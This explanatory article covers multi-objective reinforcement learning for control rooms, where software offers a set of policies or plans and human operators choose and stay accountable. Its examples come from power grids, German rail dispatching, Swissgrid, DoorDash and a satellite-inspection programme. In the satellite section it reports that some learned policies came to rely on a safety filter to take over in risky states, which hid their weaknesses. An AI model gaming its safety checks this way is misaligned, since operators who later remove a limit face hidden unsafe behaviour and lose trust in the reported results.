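# Reinforcement learning that proposes policies while human operators choose and stay accountable

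## Operators, policies and competing objectives

Operators in control rooms watch electricity grids, railways and spacecraft and decide what each system does next. Much of their work is choosing between options with different trade-offs, such as a higher cost for a larger safety margin. Researchers and some grid companies now build software that generates several options, each with a different balance of objectives. The operator picks one and is accountable for the result. Some of this software uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a rule for acting by trial and error, and some uses older optimisation methods. The arrangement is called *human in command* when software only proposes and a person decides whether, when and how to use the proposals. Most of the detailed evidence comes from high-voltage electricity grids.

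### An overload forecast for tomorrow

Every power line has a thermal limit. A line that carries too much power heats up and can sag dangerously close to the ground or damage equipment (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Operators cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer, because physics determines how it spreads over the network. When one line goes out of service, its share of the power moves onto the others, so operators plan for failures in advance. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits even if any single element fails. The *N-1 loading* is the heaviest load on any line in the worst such case, as a percentage of that line's limit.

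Suppose tomorrow's forecast shows strong wind in the north and an N-1 loading of 118% on a line running south, from noon until eight in the evening. The operator has two main remedies. One is to change the topology, the way lines and substations connect. Opening a switch inside a substation can split it into two electrically separate parts, which moves power from the crowded line to emptier ones at almost no cost. The other is redispatch, which is expensive because the grid company pays power plants south of the bottleneck to produce more and plants north of it to produce less. Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) puts Germany's provisional costs for redispatch, related trading and reserve plants at about €3.07 billion in 2025. ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* reports EU-wide costs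 of €4.3 billion in 2024 for adjusting about as much electricity as Austria consumes in a year.

Operators therefore try switching first. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), who built a tool to search for switching actions at the grid company Elia Group, report in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* that operators mostly do this by hand and from experience. The search takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and Belgian operators aim for under 30. Switching need not remove the whole overload, since redispatch can deal with the rest. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, describe similar habits at the French grid operator RTE, where operators think of a remedy and then check it in a simulator. They add that switching is quick but starting a power plant can take hours, so an operator who waits to see whether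 the overload arrives may no longer have time to start one.

If switching is nearly free, why not switch as much as possible? Because the fully connected grid is the one that operators understand best, and each split moves away from it. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, list four quantities that the Dutch grid operator TenneT wants to keep low over a day: the worst N-1 loading, the largest number of extra splits open at one time, the number of topology changes, and the hours spent away from the normal topology. Each change wears the equipment and carries a small risk of a fault or a mistake. Here are four candidates for tomorrow, with invented figures and only two of the objectives:

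| Candidate | Worst N-1 loading | Topology changes |
|---|---|---|
| A: leave the grid as it is | 118% | 0 |
| B: split one substation at noon, rejoin it at eight | 104% | 2 |
| C: split several substations in turn | 96% | 5 |
| D: a different series of splits | 104% | 4 |

There is no reason to choose D, since B achieves the same loading with fewer changes. There is no right choice among A, B and C until someone decides how much extra switching to accept for lower loading.

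### One reward, then several

Reinforcement learning describes this kind of problem with a small vocabulary. The *state* is a snapshot of the system: for a grid, its topology, the flow on each line, what generators produce and what customers consume. An *action* is something that can be done in that state, such as splitting a substation. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well and low when, say, a line overloads. The *policy* is the rule for acting. In the formal definition by Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, it assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. The *value* of a policy π is the total reward it can expect to collect:

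V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training means trying actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting the policy to raise its value. Much of the grid research uses Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE that advances in five-minute steps. Van der Sar and colleagues mention a competition grid with only 36 substations but roughly 65,000 available actions.

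All of this assumes one number per step. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) replaces it with a list of numbers, one for each objective, so the value of a policy becomes a list too: V(π) = (V₁, V₂, …, V_d) for d objectives. Two policies can now each be better on something. The simplest way to rank them is a weighted sum,

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

where the weights w are positive and add up to 1. Only their ratio affects the ranking, so the grid example can use rounder numbers. Charge each candidate one penalty point per percentage point of loading, and some further number of points per topology change. At one point per change, C wins with 101 penalty points against 106 for B and 118 for A. At four points B wins, and at eight the best thing to do is nothing.

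*Pareto dominance* compares candidates without using weights. Policy π′ dominates policy π if Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every objective i and Vᵢ(π′) > Vᵢ(π) for at least one. The inequalities are reversed for quantities such as loading, where lower is better. B dominates D, but nothing dominates A, B or C. Undominated candidates form the *Pareto front*. This front can contain candidates that are not the best under any choice of weights, so the MORL literature uses a separate term, the *convex coverage set*, for those that are the best under some weights.

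Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. If so, the extra machinery is unnecessary, and the designer should just find the right weights and train one policy. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) objects to how this goes in practice. An engineer guesses some weights, trains a policy, dislikes the behaviour, changes the weights and trains again. Doubling the weight on power output does not double the power output, so the engineer can't reliably predict what a change will do. Worse, the engineer ends up settling questions that belong to someone else, such as how much flood risk a government should accept for the sake of irrigation. The paper's best evidence,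 though modest, is a concrete case involving a wet clutch, a machine part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. An early study trained a controller with both aims combined into one reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several ways of combining the aims and found better controllers.

The grid example shows another weakness of weighted sums that no tuning will fix. A weighted sum treats every percentage point of loading alike, but for an operator, going from 101% to 99% takes a line from overloaded to acceptable, while going from 81% to 79% hardly matters. Hayes and colleagues make the general point that a linear formula cannot represent nonlinear preferences, and operating limits make an operator's preferences nonlinear.

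### A plan can be read, a policy cannot

The candidates in the table are *plans*, which are fixed sequences of actions for a known period. Groeneveld and colleagues define theirs as an ordered list of 24 topologies, one for each hour of the coming day. Consecutive hours often share a topology, so the list can be shortened. Candidate B fits on three lines: normal until noon, one substation split until eight, then normal again. An operator can read every action in the plan before approving it. Groeneveld and colleagues produce such plans without training an RL policy, using software that searches every possibility within set bounds. The tool by Westerbeck and colleagues does not train one either; it mutates topologies at random and keeps a varied collection of good ones.

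A policy has to cover every situation that might come up, which is more than anyone can list. Hayes and colleagues point out that the number of states is infinite if any part of the state is continuous, such as the water level in a lake. Line loadings are continuous too. Even sorting the loadings of twenty lines into ten bands each gives 10²⁰ combinations, and although physics rules out most of them, no one will read through the rest. Part of a policy can sometimes be described in a sentence. For example, the controller in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) responds to congestion by simulating both a topology change and a redispatch, and uses whichever lowers the heaviest line load more. But a trained neural network supplies the topology change, and this description doesn't specify which one it will supply in a given state.

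Instead of reading a policy, people run it many times and look at what happened, or at average scores. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, show that policies with similar scores can behave very differently. They altered a standard test problem, in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, by placing treasures on both the left and the right of the map. Policies with similar scores then headed in opposite directions. If the submarine were a naval vessel and the left side belonged to a foreign state, this difference would matter enormously, but an operator could not see it from the scores. The paper's method records 50 runs of each policy, compresses them into a numerical description of behaviour, and flags pairs of policies that score alike but act differently. This is useful, though a person still has to judge whether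 a flagged difference is harmful, and 50 runs is a small sample for rare events. If a situation arises in one run in a hundred, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 contains it.

Plans also carry risks, and policies have advantages. Groeneveld and colleagues compute their plans as if the forecast were certain, and they warn that a loading below 100% in their simplified calculation does not establish that voltages will hold or that the grid will stay stable. An operator who reads a plan in full knows what will be switched but not what the weather will do. A policy can respond when the wind picks up two hours early, but whoever approves it has approved actions that no one has yet seen. One compromise is to run a policy on tomorrow's forecast and record what it does. The operator can check and approve the resulting plan like any other, but that plan does not show how the same policy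 would behave on a different day.

### Learn, select, execute

The literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) has a standard setup in which a person chooses from a finished set of policies. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) call it the *decision support scenario* in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. In the learning or planning phase, an algorithm produces a set of policies that covers the preferences the user might have. In the selection phase, the user picks one, and in the execution phase, that policy runs. Methods that train a single compromise policy skip the selection phase. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining MORL policies, uses this difference to divide the field into single-policy and multi-policy approaches.

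Roijers and colleagues distinguish decision support from a similar scenario in which the weights become known only after planning. For example, a transport company that must balance delays against pollution might not know next month's price of pollution credits. It can prepare a set of policies now, and a computer can select the best one once the price is known. Decision support is for cases where no such price ever becomes available. Their example is a railway line that would speed up travel but spoil a beautiful view, where the members of the committee in charge disagree about the view.

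An economist could reply that the view can be priced by the fall in nearby house values. Roijers and colleagues accept that such a conversion is possible in principle, but they argue that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They cite decision analysis, where the usual practice is to show the alternatives before asking for preferences. With the options in the table, an operator would probably find it easier to choose between B and C than to say how many percentage points of loading one topology change is worth. Engineering work led Westerbeck and colleagues to a similar position. They found it difficult to put explicit costs on the risks of heavy switching, so their tool presents a range of trade-offs instead.

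Most research effort has gone into the learning phase. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, complain that studies typically stop once they have produced a set of policies. They call selection "an integral part of solving" the problem because the user benefits only from the one policy that runs. A set that contains the perfect policy is little use to someone who picks a poor one, which is easy to do when the set is large or infinite. This is why they are interested in software that asks users about their preferences. Hayes and colleagues likewise treat the choice of selection method as a separate design step whenever a project produces more than one policy.

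The argument assumes that the user already has a consistent ranking of outcomes, if only implicitly, and that selection uncovers it. But users change their minds, and sometimes they learn what they care about by looking at the options. Hayes and colleagues allow for this with a "review and adjust" scenario. In their example, a city trains traffic policies with total pollution as one objective, and a map of the results then shows heavy pollution around a school. Choosing more carefully from the original set would not have helped, so the right response is to add an objective for sensitive places and train again.

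The stakes of a selection also depend on whether the operator is choosing a plan, which is chosen again the next day, or a policy, which could stay in service for months. Operators in control rooms also have limited time to decide. Westerbeck and colleagues want their software to finish within 15 minutes, because people need the rest of the 30 or 45 minutes available to review the proposals.

### Feedback during training

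People can also influence a policy before it is finished. In *interactive reinforcement learning*, a person watches the software act and gives feedback that changes some part of the learning algorithm (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The feedback may add to the reward, correct the policy by recommending an action, steer the trial and error towards promising situations, or adjust the estimates of value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements help to define the objective, as a sub-field of interactive reinforcement learning.

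Training a policy through human feedback differs from choosing among finished policies. A trainer's signal alters the policy, and its effect can be hard to trace. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that a person's reaction always comes some time after the action that prompted it and may concern one moment or a whole sequence, so the algorithm has to infer which behaviour the feedback refers to. An operator who selects from a finished set leaves the candidates unchanged, and the choice is a single event with known alternatives, made by an identifiable person. The trainer and the operator may be different people.

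The two can be combined. Hayes and colleagues describe an *interactive decision support* scenario in which the user ranks provisional solutions during training. Someone planning a journey may be unable to put a price on comfort but can rank three itineraries, and the algorithm then concentrates on the kind of solution that person seems to prefer. This saves effort on policies nobody wants, but it also narrows the final choice. Hayes and colleagues class this scenario among those that produce a single policy, so unless the designers deliberately keep several, the operator can only accept or reject that one.

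## How human command differs from autonomous control

An operator who can only accept or reject one proposal has less control than an operator who chooses among five. People use *human in command* for both arrangements, and sometimes for systems in which software decides and a person only has to be able to explain the decision.

### In command, in the loop, on the loop

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups. In May 2017 it adopted an opinion on the effects of AI on society, and its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a "human-in-command approach". Catelijne Muller, who led the work on the opinion, wanted people to keep technical control over machines at all times and also to decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which tasks to hand over. A hospital that declines to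 buy a diagnostic system is in command in this second sense.

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI defined *human in command* alongside two other phrases in its ethics guidelines. The European Commission presents all three as ways to achieve human oversight, and the web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the definitions. *Human in the loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the expert group considered impossible or undesirable in many cases. *Human on the loop* means that a person can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. *Human in command* means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it in any particular situation. The EU's AI Act also includes the ability to decide not to use a system, in the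 European Commission's *Article 14*.

By these definitions, a person can switch a system on and be in command of it without taking part in any of the decisions it makes. Muller accepted something close to this. In Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (2018), she proposes that people should take high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could take other decisions as long as a human being can explain its reasons, and she describes that human being as "in command". People who disagree about policy also use the phrase. When the EESC adopted another opinion on AI by 142 votes to 103, its Employers' Group opposed the text and invoked the human-in-command principle in support of its own position.

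*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) uses "human in command" much more narrowly. The paper examines how Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow describe their customer-service software. It applies the term when the software drafts a complete reply that a person must approve before it goes to the customer. The 2019 guidelines would call this "human in the loop", since a person can step in at every cycle. Wulf and colleagues use "in the loop" for software that works alone until its confidence falls below a threshold, typically around 60% in one ServiceNow product, and then passes the case to a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls the lack of a clear definition of that term a recognised problem. A draft European standard, described in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is meant to provide terminology for human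 oversight.

Control-room researchers have their own scheme. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out three modes of interaction for AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on power grids, railways and air traffic:

- In *AI-assisted full human control*, software may gather and combine information and even suggest decisions, but people carry out every action. GridOptions, a tool that offers grid operators several plans against overloads, works only in this mode.
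- In *joint human-AI decision-making*, people and software can each observe, decide and act independently, so they need to keep each other informed about who is doing what.
- In *full AI-based control*, software performs whole functions by itself, and a person combines those functions to complete a task. Ideally the operator never has to intervene in them, but after a fault the operator must be able to take over in as much detail as necessary.

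In the last of these, a person still decides which functions to use. An operator who selects a policy and lets it run has made a real choice, but that arrangement fits there better than under full human control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not think one division of work suits every situation. They want the current version of GridOptions to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more autonomous mode.

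### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Since the labels overlap so much, it is more useful to ask what the operator controls: who sets the trade-off between objectives, who makes a proposal take effect, what happens if the operator does nothing, and how long a choice binds.

| Arrangement | Who sets the trade-off? | Who commits the system? | What if the operator does nothing? | How long does the choice bind? |
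|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Usually the designers, through the objective they give the software | The operator, each time | The action does not happen | As long as that action has effects |
| Approving a plan | The operator, by choosing among candidates | The operator, once for the whole plan | No new plan starts | For the period of the plan, such as a day |
| Selecting a policy | The operator, from the trade-offs that training has produced | The operator starts the policy, which then chooses each action | Before selection, no policy starts; after it, the policy keeps acting | Until someone stops or replaces the policy |
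| Autonomous control | The designers, or a learned policy | The software | The software keeps acting | The operator makes no choice; the design applies until engineers change it |

Human control changes most between approving a plan and selecting a policy. If an operator takes a phone call while comparing plans for tomorrow, no plan takes effect until the call ends, but a policy that is already running keeps switching lines during the call. Software could also carry out an approved plan during a call, but the operator would already have read every step.

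Doing nothing until a human approves is not always safe. Two trains heading for the same piece of track keep moving while a dispatcher decides, so a system that waits for approval also has to make approval quick.

### Approving one change at a time on German railways

DB InfraGO, which manages railway infrastructure in Germany, is piloting an assistant for train dispatchers, described in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025). The software takes a snapshot of traffic in one area and searches for the routes, speeds and train order that minimise total delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account. It has 60 seconds to find a result, and uses it only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible one. Looking 20 minutes ahead is often enough. The pilot covers six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day.

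This is conventional optimisation, with machine learning contributing only hints that speed up the search. Zieger and Richta rejected a system based mainly on machine learning because its choices are hard to explain and DB InfraGO must not discriminate between train companies. DB Regio, a train company in the same group, has tested reinforcement learning in a traffic simulation.

Dispatchers see the software's solution as separate recommendations to change the order of trains or move a train to another track or line, and do not approve it as a whole. Each recommendation appears in its own window, so the dispatcher first has to find the same trains in the main control system. If the change looks reasonable, the dispatcher phones the local signal setter, who is responsible for safe operation in a smaller area and makes the change. In the planned version, the dispatcher will accept or reject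 the recommendation on the main screen, and the signal setter will then do the same. They will need to talk only if they disagree.

Dispatchers decide whether each change goes ahead, but they have little influence over the trade-off between trains, because the software's objective already fixes how much one train's delay counts against another's. In the workflow that Zieger and Richta describe, a dispatcher who wants a different balance can reject a recommendation but cannot ask to see three alternatives.

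Approval also takes time that dispatchers may not have. Zieger and Richta report that the current procedure leaves recommendations unused, especially when many conflicts occur at once. DB InfraGO most wants the assistant's help in those situations.

### From advice to autopilot at Swissgrid

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, had a similar problem and responded by removing the approval step. Electricity generation must always match consumption to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they differ, Swissgrid activates *control energy*, paying suppliers to correct the difference. The operator has to predict the size of the imbalance and then buy in the cheapest suitable market.

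Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how a tool called the Optimizer took over activating control energy at Swissgrid. It began as decision support. Control-room staff, who had activated control energy for decades, were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so long to use. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot. The Optimizer now forecasts the need for control energy, selects the most economical offers and activates them without operator approval. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

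Swissgrid's managers and engineers have thus decided in advance what the software should aim for, and an operator who does nothing lets it continue. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, gives no figures for savings or mistakes. The article calls the tool AI but doesn't name a training method, so the tool should not count as a deployment of reinforcement learning. The article is still useful evidence about human command, because under the old arrangement operators had full authority over proposals they rarely had time to consider.

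### A learned policy that sets the weights

The Optimizer always searches for low-cost options. At DoorDash, a food-delivery company, software also adjusts the trade-off itself, and this software does use reinforcement learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes the system. One courier can often carry several orders, which saves courier time but can make customers wait. A conventional optimiser assigns orders to couriers, using a weight that sets how much fast delivery counts. About every 20 seconds, a learned policy multiplies that weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 (the company's standard setting), 1.1 or 1.2, based on each store's outstanding orders, courier waiting time and supply of couriers. The optimiser still makes every assignment and enforces the practical constraints.

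Wu and colleagues trained the policy on records from earlier deliveries, with the reward

r = −average(α · delivery time + β · extra courier time)

Delivery time runs from order to drop-off. Extra courier time is the time a courier spends beyond a direct trip from store to customer. People still influence the trade-off indirectly, because the engineers choose α and β, while the policy sets the weights that the optimiser uses. The engineers settled on α = 0.9 because it gave a balanced mix of multipliers and kept the policy from always favouring either speed or shared trips.

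In a two-week experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly assigned about 4,000 regions to the learned policy or the fixed weight, and re-randomized them every two hours. The policy raised the share of orders on shared trips by about half a percentage point, from 47.5%, and cut courier time per delivery by about 1.3 seconds, from roughly 1,160 seconds. Average delivery time did not change significantly. The gains were small, and Wu and colleagues warn that the policy's reliability depends heavily on the market staying stable.

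Dispatchers could not choose the weights themselves, because the paper estimates that a full rollout involves about 173 million choices a day. If a person needed five seconds to approve each one, DoorDash would need 10,000 people working at any given time, day and night. One poor choice also does limited harm, since the multiplier can change the weight by only 20% and the next choice comes 20 seconds later. Grid operators, by contrast, make far fewer choices about topology, and a mistake can overload a line.

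### What people know and what they have time for

Marot and colleagues at the French grid operator RTE argue that a critical system needs coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, and that only people can reasonably provide them today. Coordination matters because several operators act on the same connected grid at once, and one operator's remedy can add to the load in a neighbour's area.

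People may also have information that the software lacks. DB InfraGO's assistant ignores conflicts in which two journeys need the same train or crew, partly because it does not have the data. If it recommends holding a train whose driver is due to take another one ten minutes later, a dispatcher who knows this can see that both trains would be delayed. Zieger and Richta expect dispatchers and signal setters to keep using the phone when one of them has better local knowledge.

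Better software could weaken some of these arguments. Engineers can add crew schedules to a model, and Zieger and Richta already describe how the assistants for neighbouring areas could exchange their results. But more data will not make software answerable for a blackout. Even so, responsibility alone is a weak reason to keep a person in the control room if that person has no time to examine anything. Under guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), human oversight counts as effective only when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

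The case for autonomy rests on speed, workload and scale. Marot and colleagues accept much of it. They write that operators can no longer supervise everything on dozens of screens, and they expect the amount of data to grow 100 to 1,000 times. They propose an assistant that helps operators set priorities while the operators stay in charge. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*. They argue that in networks with more than 10,000 journeys a day, small disruptions spread and any local fix affects the whole system, while dispatchers have little time to react.

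Castagna and colleagues trained two RL policies, one to decide when each train enters the network and one to choose its route. In a simulator with 7 to 80 trains, nearly twice as many trains reached their destinations with the two policies combined as with simpler rules or a single RL policy. Fewer than 5% of trains ended up permanently stuck. But the simulated trains all ran at the same speed and communicated perfectly, and 80 trains are far fewer than 10,000 journeys. Castagna and colleagues say that scale and real-world reliability remain open questions.

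The choice between human command and autonomous control seems better guided by how often a decision comes up, and how long an operator has to consider it, than by a general preference for people or machines. Wulf and colleagues conclude that mandatory approval takes more attention per item than any other mode and suits small numbers of decisions. It suits planning tomorrow's grid topology, since an operator has only a few plans to review. Balancing the grid all day or setting weights for thousands of restaurants involves too many decisions for it.

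### Choosing a satellite's policy

Having an operator select a policy could combine a human choice of trade-off with the speed of software. The US Air Force Research Laboratory explored this in STARS, a three-year programme on satellites that inspect other satellites. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, hope the approach will let a few operators supervise many spacecraft. Close approaches without human help have a mixed record. The DART spacecraft collided with its target in 2005 after a series of faults, but the Orbital Express experiment succeeded two years later.

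In the STARS design, the operator enters a preference, such as saving time or saving fuel. The interface then shows several courses of action, each from a different algorithm, with their expected trajectories. The operator picks one or substitutes a manual plan. If the operator picks a pretrained RL policy, that policy then controls the satellite's movements.

A safety filter checks each movement that the policy requests. Engineers write each safety limit i as a function hᵢ of the satellite's state x, so that hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 whenever the satellite respects the limit. For a minimum distance, h could be the actual distance minus the minimum. If the policy requests a control u_des, such as a burst of thrust, one version of the filter applies the control u that minimises

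‖u_des − u‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i

Each BCᵢ is a condition that keeps the satellite from crossing limit i. A request that satisfies all the conditions goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the request as little as possible to satisfy them. Another version hands control to a backup controller if the request would take the satellite outside the limits.

The filter gives operators more control than the policy does. They can rank the limits by priority, change their values or turn them off. Hobbs and colleagues had also hoped to let operators adjust the weights on mission goals during flight. The team trained a policy that could follow a range of weights, and it used much less fuel than standard RL policies, but the method was not mature enough for the interface. Operators could instead pick a policy with a particular balance, such as one that saves fuel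 or a more aggressive one. After that, they had few ways to direct specific actions beyond overriding the policy with scripted commands. The team evaluated the design in simulation for a hypothetical mission and left studies with operators for later, so nobody yet knows how well people would use these controls.

Hobbs and colleagues describe selecting a policy as delegation. The word fits because an operator who selects a policy leaves it some decisions that approving a plan would have settled. Similarly, a passenger can ask for a careful driver, set a speed limit and demand to stop, but the driver still decides when to overtake. The satellite's operator chooses a general balance between fuel and time, but if the other satellite starts to tumble, the policy may steer the operator's satellite off the trajectory shown on the screen.

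The safety limits do not fully make up for this. They can prevent a collision, but the policy still chooses among many safe movements. The filter can also hide weaknesses in a policy. When the STARS team trained policies with the filter running, some learned to let it take over in risky states, unless the reward penalised each correction. An operator who later turned off one of the limits could expose behaviour that the filter had been correcting.

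An operator who selects a policy for the next ten minutes, within tight limits, may delegate less than one who approves a week-long plan that nobody has read carefully. The operator's control also depends on which policies are available. If training has produced only a fuel-saving policy and an aggressive one, an operator who wants something in between has no suitable policy to select.

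## Training a set of policies with different priorities

Training again with intermediate weights can produce a policy between a fuel-saving one and an aggressive one, but each run takes computing time, and different weights often lead to the same policy. Hayes and colleagues use the term *outer loop* for methods that repeat single-objective training with one set of weights after another. They warn that a naive loop may relearn the same policy several times, or need very small changes in the weights to avoid missing a policy.

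In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) used a more efficient loop to train policies for switching a power grid's connections. The team, from the grid companies 50Hertz and TenneT and Delft University of Technology, wanted to give operators a set of policies to choose from. To their knowledge, nobody had trained such a set for this problem before. Their test grid has five substations and runs in the Grid2Op simulator, where each episode covers a week.

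### Three rewards

The first reward concerns line loading. At each step, it is the sum of m² over all lines, where m is the unused share of a line's thermal limit, or zero if the line is overloaded. A line at 50% of its limit contributes 0.25, a line at 90% contributes 0.01, and an overloaded line contributes nothing, whether it is at 101% or 150%.

Lautenbacher and colleagues took this formula from a series of grid-control competitions, and many other studies use it. It doesn't match operators' concerns very well, because reducing a line's loading from 50% to 40% adds 0.11 to the reward, while reducing it from 95% to 85% adds only 0.02. The formula also uses the flows at that moment, not the N-1 loading that operators plan around.

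The second reward depends on how many substations the simulator counts with connections that differ from the default topology. The policy receives a positive reward if the count is zero, a small penalty up to a threshold and a larger penalty beyond it. The third reward, for switching frequency, has similar steps but depends on the number of switching actions so far in a fixed interval, such as an hour or a day.

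Reducing deviation can conflict with reducing switching frequency, though the two goals sound similar. Splitting a substation on Monday morning and rejoining it on Sunday night takes only two switches, but the grid spends the whole week away from its default. If the substation is instead split for an hour every afternoon, the grid is away from its default for only seven hours that week, but this takes fourteen switches.

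### One policy for one set of weights

For each set of weights, the team trained a policy with a multi-objective version of *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. Ordinary PPO trains the policy alongside a *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow from each state. An action's *advantage* is the difference between the reward it leads to and the reward the critic predicted. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

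In the multi-objective version, the critic has one output per objective. Each action therefore gets three advantages, which the algorithm combines using the weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃

Suppose splitting a substation has an advantage of +0.8 for line loading, −0.5 for deviation and −0.3 for switching. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the combined advantage is 0.48 − 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.32, so the policy learns to split it more often in such states. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the combined advantage is −0.16, so the policy learns to leave the substation as it is.

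Because this is a plain weighted sum, it has much the same effect as adding the rewards together first and training an ordinary policy on the total. Each run produces one policy with one fixed trade-off. After training, the team runs the policy in the simulator and records its average result on each objective separately. The outer loop needs these separate results because, with equal weights, a score of 6 could come from results of 10 and 2 or 3 and 9.

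### Choosing the next weights

Mossalam, Assael and colleagues built the outer loop, *deep optimistic linear support*, by combining an older planning method with neural networks (*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). Two objectives are enough to show how it works. The policies below are invented, and their letters are unrelated to the plans in the earlier table. Higher values are better. The first objective has weight w, and the second has weight 1 − w.

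The loop starts at the extremes. Training with all the weight on the first objective gives policy A = (10, 2), and training with all the weight on the second gives B = (3, 9). Their scores at any other weight are

A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Policies A and B tie at w = 0.5, where both score 6. Mossalam and colleagues call a weight like this a *corner weight*. It is the most promising place to look for a new policy, since A does better on one side and B on the other.

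If the first run found the best possible result on the first objective, no policy can exceed 10 on it. By the same reasoning, no policy can exceed 9 on the second. At equal weights, then, no policy can score more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. This is the optimistic bound, and it leaves room for a new policy to improve the score by up to 3.5.

Training at equal weights finds C = (7, 7), which scores 7 at every weight. C ties with A where 2 + 8w = 7, at w = 0.625, and with B where 9 − 6w = 7, at w = 1/3. The loop next trains at one of these two weights. If C is the best policy at equal weights, no policy's two values can add up to more than 14. With this added limit, the most optimistic values are (10, 4) at w = 0.625 and (5, 9) at w = 1/3.

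| Policies so far | Corner weight w | Best score so far | Optimistic bound | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| A, B, C | 0.625 | 7 | 7.75 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | 1/3 | 7 | 7.67 | 0.67 |

The loop trains at 0.625 next because the possible gain is slightly larger there. If neither of the remaining runs finds anything better, the loop stops after five runs with three policies. If every run also found the best policy for its weights, then A, B and C form a complete convex coverage set.

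The second condition is a strong assumption. In the planning problems the original method was designed for, the solver can calculate how far its answer might be from the best. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee this, so Mossalam and colleagues treat every result as if it were the best and use the bound only to prioritize weights for training. If the first run found (8, 2) instead of (10, 2), the loop would treat 8 as the maximum for the first objective and might skip weights that were worth training. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), which also works through corner weights, proves that its method finds the whole convex coverage set in a finite number of steps. But the proof requires a finite number of states and a training procedure that returns an optimal policy each time. Line loadings are continuous, and nobody can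 check that a neural network's policy is optimal for a large grid.

With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle. The loop starts at the triangle's corners, and the later corner weights are typically points where three policies tie. Lautenbacher and colleagues stop after a fixed number of runs, so they know in advance roughly how much computing they need.

A new run can also start from the network already trained at the nearest weights, since similar weights tend to have similar best policies. When Mossalam and colleagues tested this on a version of the submarine problem, copying everything except the network's last layer worked better than copying the whole network, and much better than starting from scratch.

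### The policy that no weights select

A fourth policy, D = (8, 5), is on the Pareto front. None of the others dominates it, because A is worse on the second objective and B and C are worse on the first. Its score is 5 + 3w, which beats C only if w is above 2/3 and beats A only if w is below 0.6. No weight meets both conditions. D comes closest at w = 0.625, where it scores 6.875 against 7 for A and C.

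The loop does not search for D and would discard it if a run produced it by accident, because the algorithm adds a new policy to the set only if that policy beats all the others under some weights.

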